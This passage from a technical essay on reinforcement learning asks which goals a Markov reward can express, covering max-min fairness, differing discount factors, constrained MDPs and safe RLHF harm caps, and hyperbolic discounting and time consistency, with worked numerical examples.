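This makes strict priorities hard to detect from behavior. An observer who sees an optimal policy in one known environment can explain it equally well by a strict priority or by a heavy weight on the first objective. To tell them apart, the observer needs an environment where the agent can gain a lot on the second objective by giving up very little on the first. Even if the agent refuses that trade, the observer can only rule out weights up to a certain size.

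A weighted sum of the two objectives can't capture the max-min objective, because no choice of weights makes the coin toss between Carol's favorite and Dan's favorite the only optimal policy.

### Fairness on average and fairness in each case

"Maximize what the worse-off person gets" has another reading. So far we have computed each person's expected return and then taken the smaller one. We could instead take the smaller return in each history and then compute the expectation.

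The order matters. If the agent tosses a coin to choose between the favorites, each person expects 0.5, but one of them always ends up with 0. The coin toss therefore scores 0.5 on the first reading and 0 on the second, while the compromise scores 0.4 on both. The compromise is best on the second reading, and for a single choice like this, an ordinary reward can express that ranking by assigning 0.4 to the compromise and 0 to each favorite.

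Over many steps, the second reading is harder to express. Always staying and always switching both give Carol and Dan an expected 5 each. But always staying gives 10 to one of them and 0 to the other, depending on the starting room, while always switching gives about 5.26 to one and 4.74 to the other. The expected minimum is therefore 0 for always staying and about 4.74 for always switching.

An agent with memory can do better. With a discount factor of 0.9, some sequence of moves from each starting room divides the discounted steps exactly 5 to 5. No stationary policy achieves this in every history, because the right move depends on how much each person has already received.

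Skalse and Abate use a similar observation to explain why a max-min objective may have no stationary optimal policy. But they define the objective as the minimum of expected returns, and memory never helps to maximize that, because every policy has a stationary counterpart with the same occupancies. The agent may still need to randomize. Memory may be necessary if the agent maximizes the expected minimum instead, although it then never needs to randomize.

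### Objectives with different discount factors

Theorem 1 assumes that all the rewards share a discount factor. If they don't, even a plain sum can be impossible to express. Pitis, Bailey and Ba argued this in a 2022 workshop paper, which Skalse and Abate summarize. Pitis later developed a general version based on Harsanyi's theorem.

Pitis describes an agent that chooses between work and play at every step. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work gives a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. If we add the two returns, playing forever is worth 1 and working forever is worth 3. Playing once and then working forever is worth 0.5 + 0.9 · 3 = 3.2, which is the best plan. But if the agent recalculates at every step, it will always play now and put off work until the next step, so it ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the three plans.

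The best plan, "play once, then work", requires the agent to remember whether it has already played. There is only one state, so a deterministic stationary policy must either always work or always play. At least one of these two policies is optimal under any Markov reward, so no Markov reward makes "play once, then work" the only optimal plan.

Pitis proves that this problem is unavoidable if the combined preferences must be dynamically consistent, meaning that today's preferences about tomorrow's choice match the preferences held tomorrow. Each step multiplies the first objective by its discount factor γ₁ and the second by γ₂. A sum with fixed weights and a single discount factor γ keeps the two objectives in the same proportion only if γ₁ = γ₂ = γ.

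We can fix this by letting the weights change and recording them in the state, which takes one extra number per objective. At the first step, play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3. At the second, play is worth 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25 and work 0.9 · 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent switches to work and works from then on. The reward is Markov in the enlarged state, though not in the original one.

### Is one reward enough?

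These results bear on a disputed proposal by Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximization of reward. For instance, a squirrel that minimizes hunger needs to recognize nuts, plan where to store them and remember where they are. Silver and colleagues say that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and regard multi-objective learning as a special case.

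Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that a single reward is the special case, because it is a vector with one component. They also say that linear weights miss some efficient trade-offs, which are options that can't be made better for one party without being made worse for another. The compromise worth (0.4, 0.4) is an example if the agent can't toss a coin. They add that no single number can represent a lexicographic order.

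The first of these objections is weaker in an MDP where the agent can randomize. The possible pairs of expected returns then form a convex set, so every efficient trade-off is optimal under some non-negative weights, although it may tie with others. The objection still applies if the agent must use a deterministic policy, or if the goal depends on the returns in each history rather than on their expected values.

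Vamplew and colleagues also point out that animals have separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and pain, and that the brain values food more highly when the animal is hungry. This doesn't count against a single reward, because a Markov reward can depend on the state, which includes the animal's hunger. They add that pain requires an immediate response while hunger can wait. This is a harder objection to answer, because it resembles the problem of different discount factors, but it only shows that the reward may have to depend on more of the past.

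The hypothesis of Silver and colleagues also doesn't require every goal to fit a Markov reward. They distinguish it from the reward hypothesis, and their reward comes from an environment that may depend on history. They accept that a suitably chosen reward can induce any behavior, but say they are claiming something much stronger, that abilities will arise from rewards nobody designed to produce them. Limits on what a Markov reward can express don't refute that claim, though they do refute the idea that a single Markov reward covers multi-objective problems in general.

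Some of the other advantages that Vamplew and colleagues claim for vector rewards have little to do with what a single reward can express. An agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when priorities change. People can also inspect its trade-offs, such as the one a self-driving car makes between travel time and the risk of injury.

Miura shows that vector rewards can express more if we set thresholds on their values. For example, suppose the task is to act differently in the two alternating states X and Y, starting in X. Action 2 gives a reward of (1, −1), action 1 gives (0, 0), and we accept any policy whose two values are at least 2 and −8, respectively. The discounted number of times the agent takes action 2 must then be between 2 and 8. This rule accepts policies 12 (4.74) and 21 (5.26) and rejects 11 (0) and 22 (10).

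Thresholds of this kind can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from the rest, as long as no acceptable policy has the same occupancies as an unacceptable one. This is because deterministic policies are corners of the polytope of occupancy measures, and a hyperplane can separate any corner from all the others, so we need at most one component for each unacceptable policy.

But the agent no longer maximizes anything, since every policy that meets the thresholds is equally acceptable. Bowling and colleagues note that gaining the extra expressiveness of vector rewards means giving up at least one of their axioms. Some randomizing policies that the designer may not want also meet the thresholds. An agent that chooses between the two actions at random at each step has values of 5 and −5, which meet the thresholds, even though it takes the same action in X and then in Y half of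 the time.

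## Keeping expected harm under a limit

Thresholds are more useful when the agent still has something to maximize. A constrained Markov decision process, or constrained MDP, combines a reward with limits on other quantities, such as harm, delay or energy use. With one limit, the problem is to

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ c

where J_R(π) is the policy's expected return, J_C(π) is its expected discounted harm, and c is the cap. The classic treatment is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. The cap applies to an expectation, so individual histories may exceed it.

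Suppose an agent chooses once between a risky act, which gives a reward of 1 and does 1 unit of harm, and a safe act, which gives no reward and does no harm. Its expected harm must not exceed 0.3. If the agent takes the risky act with probability p, its expected reward and expected harm both equal p. It therefore does best by taking the risky act with probability 0.3, since never taking it would give no reward and always taking it would exceed the limit.

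The designer might try to get this behavior from an ordinary reward by subtracting a penalty λ for each unit of harm. The risky act is then worth 1 − λ and the safe act 0. The agent always takes the risk if λ is below 1 and never takes it if λ is above 1. At the correct penalty, λ = 1, the reward is degenerate because every policy ties, so taking the risk 30% of the time is no better than taking it never or always. An observer who saw the agent take the risk 30% of the time could explain that policy as optimal only with a degenerate reward.

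### What the right price achieves

The penalty of 1 is still informative. Suppose we charge the agent λ per unit of harm but refund the charge on the 0.3 units it is allowed:

L(p, λ) = p − λ(p − 0.3)

This is the Lagrangian of the problem, and its multiplier λ is the weight placed on harm. When λ is below 1, the most the agent can get is 1 − 0.7λ, by always taking the risk. When λ is above 1, the most it can get is 0.3λ, by always playing safe. The lowest of these maximums is 0.3, at λ = 1, which the best policy under the cap also gets. This value of λ is also the rate at which the agent gains from a higher cap, so raising the cap by 0.01 would let it get 0.01 more.

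So the multiplier gives the value of the best policy but does not identify the policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this holds generally. With the right multiplier, every solution of the constrained problem is optimal for the penalized reward, but other policies may be too.

The tie need not include every policy. Suppose the agent in the two-room world gets a reward of 1 per step in room A, and the expected discounted number of switches is capped at 0.25. Settling in A has a value of 9.5 but takes 0.5 switches, while always staying has a value of 5 and takes none. The best policy under the cap always stays in A and leaves B with probability 1/11 at each step. Its value is 7.25, halfway between the other two. The right penalty is 9 per switch, which gives settling in A and always staying a value of 5 each, always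 switching −85, and settling in B −4. The reward with this penalty rules out pointless switching, but it doesn't determine how often the agent should leave B.

The cap on expected harm cuts through the polytope of occupancy measures, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies, and creates new corners partway along the old edges. The policies at these new corners randomize. Altman's book shows that with n caps, some optimal policy randomizes in at most n states.

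### Why no fixed reward is enough

Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, calls the attempt to replace a constraint with a fixed penalty weight the "scalarization fallacy". Every MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, so if it were enough to maximize the main reward minus the correctly weighted harm, some deterministic policy would solve the constrained problem. But in some constrained problems, including both examples above, every deterministic policy either exceeds the cap or does worse than the best randomized policy that stays within it. This argument doesn't depend on how the designer builds the reward, so for these problems no Markov reward has only the constrained solutions as its optimal policies.

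Szepesvári compares the situation to rock, paper, scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three equally often, every strategy does equally well, but only playing all three equally often leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. Here the opponent sets the penalty on harm. When the penalty is fixed at 1, every frequency gives the agent the same score, but 30% is the only one at which changing the penalty can't lower that score. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) uses a game of this sort for a wider class of goals, those that are convex functions of the occupancy measure.

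The conflict is clearer if the designer wants to rank all policies. Skalse and Abate rank policies that break the limit by how close they come to meeting it, and policies that meet it by the main reward. In the example, policies get better as p falls from 1 to 0.3 and worse as it falls further. As with the max-min objective, no Markov reward can produce this ranking. More generally, a Markov reward that ranks policies over the limit by expected harm must rank all policies that way, so it can't switch to the main reward's ranking for policies that meet the limit.

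Skalse and Abate make exceptions for rewards that rank policies identically and for limits that every policy meets or that none does better than. (The last exception isn't quite right. If the safest policies meet the limit exactly, the main reward still breaks ties among them, and a Markov reward may be unable to express that.)

### Letting the price move

Primal-dual methods adjust the penalty per unit of harm during learning. They raise it when expected harm is above the limit, lower it when expected harm is below, and keep improving the policy under the current penalty.

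Suppose the agent faces the same choice at every step, with a cap of 0.3 on its average harm per step. The penalty on harm starts at 0, rises by 0.7 after each risky act and falls by 0.3 after each safe one. The agent takes the risky act whenever the penalty is below 1. After the first step, the penalty cycles through 0.7, 1.4, 1.1, 0.8, 1.5, 1.2, 0.9, 1.6, 1.3 and 1.0. Three of these ten values are below 1, so the agent takes the risky act exactly 30% of the time. It never randomizes, and at any moment its policy for the current penalty is either "always risky", which would exceed the cap, or "always safe", which would use none of the harm the cap allows.

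Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a general version for long-run averages. If we keep updating the multiplier, the agent meets its limits in the long run with probability one, and its average reward falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the size of the multiplier's steps. But we can't stop the updates at some point and expect the current policy to be good. They therefore make the multiplier part of the state, where it in effect tracks how far the agent has fallen behind on its requirements. The agent learns in advance what to do at every value of the multiplier, which continues to be updated when the agent is in use.

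The test case has three places, and the agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two of them. An ordinary primal-dual learner has to relearn its policy whenever the multiplier crosses the critical value. In one run, the policy took about 8,000 rounds to catch up, and the agent kept violating its requirement during that time. The agent that had learned its responses in advance switched at once.

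This agent still isn't maximizing a fixed reward, even on the enlarged state, because it learns the best response to each price as if that price would last. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, do find a fixed reward. They record the total violation so far in the state, and at each step subtract the increase in a penalty on that total. The increases add up to the penalty on the final total. Ignoring some smoothing, an agent that takes N risky acts in T steps receives

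N − Λ · max(0, N − 0.3T)

Any Λ above 1 makes N = 0.3T the best choice, because the penalty applies only to harm beyond the budget and so the incentive changes exactly at the cap. As with Pitis's changing weights, the reward is Markov only on the enlarged state. Yu and colleagues' algorithm is for an agent that doesn't know its environment's transition probabilities. Its lost reward and total violation both grow at roughly the square root of the number of steps, so the average violation per step shrinks to zero.

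### Caps on language models

Constraints of this kind are now common in training language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on a reward learned from people's judgments. Safe RLHF, by Dai and colleagues, learns separate scores for helpfulness and harmfulness, then maximizes expected helpfulness while capping expected harmfulness. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as the standard constrained objective. The cap applies to the average over prompts, so a model may satisfy it even if its responses to a few prompts are very harmful. Some later methods replace this average cap with a high-confidence guarantee, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026).

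RLHF usually also penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, which breaks the ties. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) give the formula for the best policy in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*. It multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by exp(score/β) and rescales, where the score includes the weighted harm and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference model takes the risky and safe acts equally often and β is 0.1. The risky act then has a probability of 50% when the weight on harm is 1, about 30% when it is 1.085, and about 12% when it is 1.2. A fixed weight can therefore produce the constrained policy, though it has to be quite precise. This doesn't contradict Szepesvári, because the penalty for moving away from the reference model depends on the policy's own probabilities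 and so isn't a Markov reward.

Training may still fail to settle at that penalty weight. Li and colleagues point out that standard primal-dual updates may converge only when averaged over the whole run, but developers deploy the last model. Their method updates the policy and the penalty weight using predictions of the next step. They prove that the last model converges to the optimum if the policy can be any probability distribution, and to a point near it if the policy is a neural network.

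Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers should state non-negotiable requirements as constraints rather than as fixed penalties. One reason is that finding a suitable penalty can take repeated training runs. It took seven in their example of a network that must have at least half its parameters set to zero. They also worry about accountability, because lowering a penalty can pass for routine tuning, whereas raising a cap visibly relaxes the requirement. They don't extend the argument to soft preferences, for which a penalty may be the better choice.

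### Whether a cap is a rational goal

Bowling and colleagues have a different response to Szepesvári. They show that a constraint can violate both independence and continuity, two of the axioms they require of a goal. In their example, the agent chooses L or R twice, which gives four possible histories:

| History | Main reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
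| RR | 0 | 1 |

The agent maximizes the expected main reward while keeping the expected second reward at or above 0. An even chance of RL or RR meets this limit and LL doesn't, so the agent prefers the even chance. If each option is mixed half and half with RR, both mixtures meet the limit. The mixture containing LL has an expected main reward of 0.5 and the other has 0.25, so the preference reverses, which violates independence.

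For continuity, take the even chance of RL or RR as the best option, an even chance of LR or RR as the middle one, and LL as the worst. Some mixture of the best and the worst should be exactly as good as the middle option. But the best option only just meets the limit, so adding any chance of LL breaks it. (Bowling and colleagues name RR as the worst option, which can't be right because RR meets the limit.)

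The 0.3 cap violates independence even more simply. Safe is better than risky, but a 30% chance of risky and a 70% chance of safe is better than safe for certain.

Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained MDPs don't always fit their notion of "goals and purposes". On this view, a cap on expected harm isn't a rational goal, so it isn't a counterexample to the reward hypothesis.

One of Szepesvári's examples lends this some support. An agent starts on the left or on the right, and only its first step counts. On the left, moving earns 1 under the main reward and −1 under the second, and staying earns 0 under both. On the right, the agent earns 1 under both whatever it does. The agent must keep its expected second reward at or above 0. If it always starts on the left, it has to stay. If a fair coin decides where it starts, it may move whenever it starts on the left, because the 1 it could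 have earned on the right offsets the −1. The agent on the left has the same options in both cases, so it seems odd that what it may do depends on where it might have started.

But a cap on expected harm is often meant to limit actual harm over many cases. If a company runs 10,000 copies of the agent, a cap of 0.3 per copy amounts to a total budget of about 3,000 units of harm. If we treat the behavior of all the copies as one outcome, the company can value total payment and heavily penalize total harm above the budget without violating either axiom. It would then want the copies to coordinate rather than each toss its own coin. No Markov reward for a single copy expresses this preference, because the right act depends on the running total of harm across all the copies.

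Many limits also come from a law or a customer, and the designer has to meet them whether or not they satisfy the axioms. So Bowling and colleagues' reply supports the reward hypothesis only for goals that satisfy their axioms.

### Limits that must never be broken

A requirement that disaster never happen, which is a cap of zero, is easier to express than a cap of 0.3. Because harm can't be negative, a cap of zero leaves an existing face of the polytope instead of cutting through it, and the corners of that face are deterministic policies.

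In a finite, known environment where some policy is completely safe, a large enough penalty for harm makes the best safe policy optimal. This works for the same reason that a large enough weight can replace a strict priority.

No fixed penalty deters the agent from risky actions in every environment. Suppose a shortcut adds 1 to the agent's reward and a disaster subtracts 1,000. If the shortcut leads to disaster one time in 100, the expected loss is 10, and the agent avoids it. If it leads to disaster one time in 10,000, the expected loss is only 0.1, and the agent takes it. A penalty of a million would deter the agent even then, but not if the chance of disaster were one in ten million.

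An infinite penalty avoids this problem, and Yu and colleagues describe earlier work by Sootla and colleagues that uses one. But if all available policies carry some risk, they all have a value of minus infinity, so the agent is indifferent among them.

The designer can instead delete every action that could lead directly to disaster, treat any state left with no actions as a disaster too, and repeat until nothing changes. This requires knowing which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are, so it rules out the shortcut however unlikely the disaster is. Li and colleagues handle filters on a language model's outputs similarly, by redefining the set of available actions.

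When no policy is entirely safe, this procedure may leave the agent with nothing to do, and the designer has to accept some risk, which brings back the original difficulty. If the cap on the probability of disaster is one in 10,000, and the shortcut is the only source of risk and leads to disaster one time in 100, the best policy takes the shortcut at random one time in 100.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) compares a hard override with a changing penalty in simulated control tasks, using the same one-step-ahead safety check for both. The override prevents violations by construction. The agent trained with the penalty had a violation rate of up to 35.4% on a quadrotor, and the rate on that task was 59.35% by the end of training.

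## A saver whose patience changes

So far, each step of delay has multiplied a reward's weight by the same factor, γ. Economists call this exponential discounting, because a reward t steps away has weight γᵗ. People often seem to discount differently. For example, a saver may prefer 100 today to 110 tomorrow, but 110 in 31 days to 100 in 30 days. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) cites evidence that many people reverse their preferences in this way.

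No constant γ produces both preferences. The saver prefers 100 today only if 100 is more than 110γ, so γ must be below about 0.909. Delaying both payments by 30 days multiplies both sides by γ³⁰, so the saver would still prefer the 100. The same argument works if the reward is some other function of the amount of money.

Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward t days away the weight 1/(1 + kt) for some positive k. With k = 0.2, 110 tomorrow is worth 110/1.2 = 91.7, less than 100 today. But 100 in 30 days is worth 100/7 = 14.3, less than 110 in 31 days, which is worth 110/7.2 = 15.3. The first day of delay reduces a payment's value by a sixth, while the thirty-first reduces it by less than 3%. The saver is indifferent when the 100 is five days away and the 110 is six days away, since both are then worth 50.

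### Preferring differently and changing one's mind

The saver can hold both preferences today without changing any plans. A planner is time-consistent if the plan that looks best now will still look best at every later date. Gauthier (2025) notes in *Exponential Discounting under Partial Efficiency* that the reversal violates time consistency only if the saver later abandons the plan and takes the smaller payment.

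The economist Tjalling Koopmans gave the first axiomatic account of discounted utility in 1960. His stationarity axiom is about preferences at a single date. If two streams of outcomes begin with the same outcome, deleting it and moving everything else one step earlier must not change the preference between them. Our saver violates this axiom, because deleting 30 days without any payment reverses the preference.

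If the saver applies the same weights to the same delays every day, violating stationarity also leads to broken plans. Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that exponential discounting is the only time-consistent rule whose weights depend on delay alone. Let f(t) be the weight at a delay of t days. Today the saver gives the next two days weights f(1) and f(2), and tomorrow those same days will get weights f(0) and f(1). The saver makes the same trade-offs between them on both dates only if f(2)/f(1) = f(1)/f(0). By the same argument for later days, each day of delay must multiply the weight by the same factor.

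Lattimore and Hutter let the planner use a different list of weights on every date. They prove that the planner is time-consistent exactly when each later list is proportional to the original one over the days that remain. Any weights satisfy this if they are fixed to calendar dates rather than delays. For example, a saver who still uses day 0's hyperbolic weights on day 30 waits for the 110, because 110/7.2 is greater than 100/7.

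*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) considers weighting each day's reward by a negative power of the date, such as 1/t². Day 2 then counts a quarter as much as day 1, but day 101 counts 98% as much as day 100. The agent becomes more patient with age and never abandons a plan.

### Committed, naive and sophisticated planners

Suppose the saver discounts hyperbolically by delay and can choose between the two payments until day 30. A committed saver makes a binding choice on day 0 and gets 110 on day 31. A naive saver plans to wait but takes the 100 on day 30. A sophisticated saver foresees this. Viewed from day 0, 102.86 on day 31 is worth the same as 100 on day 30, so the sophisticated saver would give up as much as 7.14 of the later payment to make the choice binding. The naive saver would give up nothing, because they already expect to wait.

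Without a way to lock in a choice, a sophisticated planner may still act differently at the start. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can take 4 and stop, take 1 and then 3, or take 1, then 1, then 3. At the first step, its weights on the three steps are 2, 1 and 2, so the first plan is worth 8, the second 5 and the third 9. At the second step, its weights on the remaining two steps are 3 and 1, so taking 3 at once is worth 9 and waiting is worth only 6. A sophisticated planner foresees that it would not wait, so it takes 4 at the start.

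Under the first step's weights, a committed agent gets a value of 9, a naive agent gets 5, and a sophisticated agent gets 8 by taking 4 immediately.

If the payment for stopping at the second step drops from 3 to 1, the agent will no longer stop there, so the sophisticated agent continues at the first step and gets 9. The change doesn't affect the payments from either its old plan or its new one, so an agent maximizing a fixed weighted sum of the payments wouldn't switch between them unless they were tied. Lattimore and Hutter use a similar pair of environments to prove that sophisticated planning isn't always equivalent to maximizing a discounted sum.

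Naive planning can go very badly. Suppose an agent looks only one step ahead, and can stop for a reward of 1/2 now, 2/3 at the next step, 3/4 at the step after that, and so on. At every step it plans to stop at the next one, so it never stops and gets nothing. A sophisticated version has two consistent policies, stopping at odd steps or stopping at even steps, which yield 1/2 and 2/3. Knowing its future preferences therefore doesn't settle what the agent should do. (Game-playing programs often look a fixed number of moves ahead, though Lattimore and Hutter say that serious trouble of this kind seems rare in practice.)

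### Putting the date into the state

If the saver's weights belong to calendar dates, we can make the reward Markov by adding the date to the state. Each unit of money received on day t then gives a reward of w(t)/γᵗ, where w(t) is the weight for that day. Ordinary discounting multiplies this reward by γᵗ, which leaves w(t). If γ = 0.9 and w(30) = 1/7, each unit received on day 30 gives a reward of about 3.37, which is worth 1/7 on day 0. Over an infinite horizon, the weights must shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite, and hyperbolic weights don't. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses a version of the Bellman equation to extend its results to date-based weights that decay faster than exponential ones.

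This repair lets a reward represent the committed saver, but not someone who prefers the later payment on day 0 and the earlier one on day 30, because a single reward ranks the two payments the same way on both dates. We could choose a reward that makes taking the 100 optimal, but it would misrepresent what the saver wanted on day 0.

Paying for commitment can reveal this. Suppose a sophisticated saver accepts a guaranteed 103 on day 31 instead of an open choice between 100 on day 30 and 110 on day 31. On another occasion, when no guarantee is available, the saver takes the 100 on day 30. If only the amount and date of a payment matter, the first choice implies that 103 on day 31 is at least as good as 100 on day 30, and the second implies that 100 on day 30 is at least as good as 110 on day 31. It follows that 103 on day 31 is at least as good as 110 on the same day. An observer who assumes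 that more money is better can therefore reject every reward that depends only on amount and date, whatever its discount factor. But a reward that can also depend on the act of accepting a guarantee can explain both choices.

### Discounts that depend on the transition

Patience may also depend on the agent's situation. *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) replaces the constant γ with a factor γ(s, a, s′) between 0 and 1 for each transition from state s to state s′ under action a. A future reward is weighted by the product of the factors for the transitions before it. A factor of 0 ends the task, because rewards after that transition have no weight.

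White illustrates this with a simulated taxi that receives a small penalty for turning, doubled when it carries a passenger. If the discount factor is 0 at the moment of pickup, the agent plans only the trip to the passenger. It arrives facing the wrong way, incurs extra turning penalties, and gets a total reward of −8. With a factor of 0.1 at pickup and 0.99 elsewhere, it approaches from a better direction and gets −7.7. If the factor is instead 0 whenever the taxi is at the pickup point with a passenger, the agent hovers around that point forever, because each return cuts off the penalties of the journey.

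If the state includes the date, White's factors can also reproduce any positive, non-increasing weights on dates. The factor from one day to the next is the later day's weight divided by the earlier day's.

### A preference that no fixed discount represents

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, asks which kind of discounting follows from rational preferences. The preferences are over prospects, each consisting of a starting state and a policy to follow from there, and over lotteries between prospects. The first four of Pitis's seven axioms are the standard ones for expected utility, including independence and continuity. The other three concern time:

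- Two policies that behave identically from a state are equally good there.
- The agent ranks the policies it could follow after an action in the same way before and after taking that action (dynamic consistency).
- Following a policy for n steps and then switching to another approaches the value of following the first policy forever, as n grows.

From these axioms, Pitis derives an equation for the utility of taking action a in state s and then following policy Π:

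U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, Π)]

Before taking the action, the agent has an expected utility function over what to do next, and afterwards it has another. By dynamic consistency, both represent the same ranking of lotteries. Two expected utility functions can do this only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The constant becomes the reward R(s, a), and the multiplier becomes the discount factor Γ(s, a), which need not be the same for every state and action.

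In Pitis's example, an agent walks along a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path. It can step down one level at a time but can't climb back up. The second column below gives the utilities Pitis assigns to some routes, and the third gives their values under a fixed-discount model that fits the best choices.

| Route | Utility | Value with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay low forever | 100 | 100 |
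| From middle, step down at once | 80 | 80 |
| From middle, step down after one step's delay | 70 | 70 |
| Stay in the middle forever | 0 | −20 |
| From high, go down to low at once | 70 | 70 |
| From high, go down after one step's delay | 60 | 60 |
| Stay high forever | 50 | −30 |

The utilities satisfy all seven axioms, but no fixed discount factor represents them. From the high path, going down at once is 20 better than staying there forever, while going down one step later is only 10 better, so the delay halves the gain. From the middle path, the same delay reduces the gain from 80 to 70, or by an eighth. With a fixed discount factor, a one-step delay would multiply both gains by the same γ. Pitis's equation instead uses a factor of 0.5 for staying high and 0.875 for staying in the middle.

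Γ can exceed 1, as long as the future eventually counts for less. Suppose staying high gives a reward of 25 with Γ = 1.2, but half the time the agent slips to the middle path, from which it steps down for a utility of 80. The utility of trying to stay high then satisfies U = 25 + 1.2 · (0.5U + 0.5 · 80), so U = 182.5. The agent is certain to slip eventually, which keeps the utility finite. Earlier economists limited Γ to 1 by requiring every imaginable sequence of actions to have a bounded utility. Pitis replies that a chess player needn't evaluate the same opening move repeated forever.

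### Getting the best policy right and the ranking wrong

Pitis also proves that a fixed discount can recover an optimal policy. For any γ below 1, we can set

R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γ · E[U*(s′)]

where U* is the utility of an action or state when the agent behaves optimally afterwards. The values of optimal behavior then equal its true utilities. With γ = 0.9, the cliff model correctly tells the agent to step down immediately. We already know that a policy-matching reward can make any deterministic stationary policy optimal. Pitis's construction also gets the utility of each possible first action right, provided the agent behaves optimally afterwards.

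The fixed-discount model gets part of the ranking wrong. In the table, staying high forever has a value of 50 and staying in the middle forever has a value of 0, but the model reverses their order, with values of −30 and −20. Pitis shows that this reversal occurs for every γ below 1.

This matters only if the learner fails to find the optimal policy. Pitis gives a formula for the difference between utility and value in a finite environment, and the difference shrinks to zero as the policy's values approach the optimum. So the fixed-discount model can still be useful for judging nearly optimal policies, though it may rank worse ones incorrectly.

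Pitis's framework covers agents whose patience depends on their circumstances, but not our reversing saver, because dynamic consistency is one of its axioms. Bowling and colleagues also use discount factors that depend on the transition, and characterize them with an axiom called temporal γ-indifference.

### Learning with hyperbolic discounts

Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, built a learning agent that discounts hyperbolically. They start from a result that Sozou published in 1998. If an agent faces a known, constant risk of dying before it collects a reward, it should discount exponentially, with γ as its chance of surviving each step. If it doesn't know the risk, it should average over the possibilities. When the hazard rate λ has an exponential distribution with mean k, the average chance of surviving t steps is exactly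 hyperbolic:

∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt)

where the integral runs over all λ from 0 upward. For our saver, the hazard might be that the promised payment falls through. If it hasn't done so in 30 days, the risk is probably low, and the chance that the promise survives one more day is 7/7.2, or about 97%.

This explains the saver's preferences on day 0, but not a change of mind on day 30. By then, a saver who learns from experience knows that the promise has held for 30 days, still puts the chance that it will hold for one more day at 97%, and waits. The saver's beliefs about the risk belong in the state, and including them makes the preferences time-consistent. Pitis's agent that chose between work and play also combined different discount factors and needed a similar fix.

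Hyperbolic weights are an average of exponential ones, so Fedus and colleagues' agent learns values for many discount factors at once and combines them. They first tested it on a single choice between paths, where path i takes i² steps and gives a reward of i at the end. The agent faced a hidden risk drawn at random for each episode. The combined estimate had a mean squared error of 0.002, while the lowest error for a single discount factor was 0.566. An agent with a single γ of 0.975 still chose the best path, so the choice of path didn't distinguish the two methods. Because the agent chose only once, the test also couldn't show whether it would abandon a plan.

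The hyperbolic agent beat a strong standard agent on 14 of 19 randomly chosen Atari games. But an agent that learned the same set of values and acted on an exponentially discounted value from that set did about as well as the hyperbolic agent. The improvement therefore came from learning about several time horizons together, and these games give no evidence that acting on hyperbolic preferences helps.

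Researchers are still exploring more flexible discounting. *AdaGamma* (2026) studies discount factors that depend on the state, and *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) combines general discounting with sensitivity to risk.

Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, asks how much of the past the state must include when preferences depend on history. For example, someone's enjoyment of a meal may depend on what they have grown used to. Haskell merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, are equally good whatever plan follows, and remain equivalent after any further step. Under conditions that include a finite horizon, this gives the smallest memory that lets the agent evaluate plans one step at a time. Haskell also assumes dynamic consistency, so adding this memory to the state can account for changing tastes but not for our saver's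 broken plan.

### Testing exponential discounting on people

Echenique, Imai and Saito (2020), in *Testable Implications of Models of Intertemporal Choice*, test exponential discounting without specifying a particular utility function for money. They assume only that utility is increasing and concave, so each additional unit of money adds no more utility than the last, and that the utility function is the same on every date.

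Two choices can be enough to fail such a test. Suppose someone can move money from today to tomorrow at 10% interest but still takes more today than tomorrow. If their utility function is concave, γ is at most 1/1.10, or about 0.909. Suppose the same person can move money from day 30 to day 31 at only 5% interest and takes more on day 31 than on day 30. Then γ must be at least 1/1.05, or about 0.952. No single γ meets both bounds, so no concave utility function with a constant discount factor fits both choices. Echenique and colleagues state a general axiom about prices and dates, and prove that a finite set of choices satisfies it exactly when some discount factor and concave utility function explain them all.

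Echenique and colleagues apply the test to two experiments in which people divided money between earlier and later dates at various interest rates. In the first, by Andreoni and Sprenger, each person made 45 such choices. The second, by Carvalho, Meier and Wang, used a similar design to study how financial resources affect decisions. Echenique and colleagues describe the number of people consistent with exponential discounting as "rather small" in both. Their earlier working paper, *Testable Implications of Quasi-Hyperbolic and Exponential Time Discounting* (2017), puts it at less than half of the participants in the Andreoni and Sprenger data.

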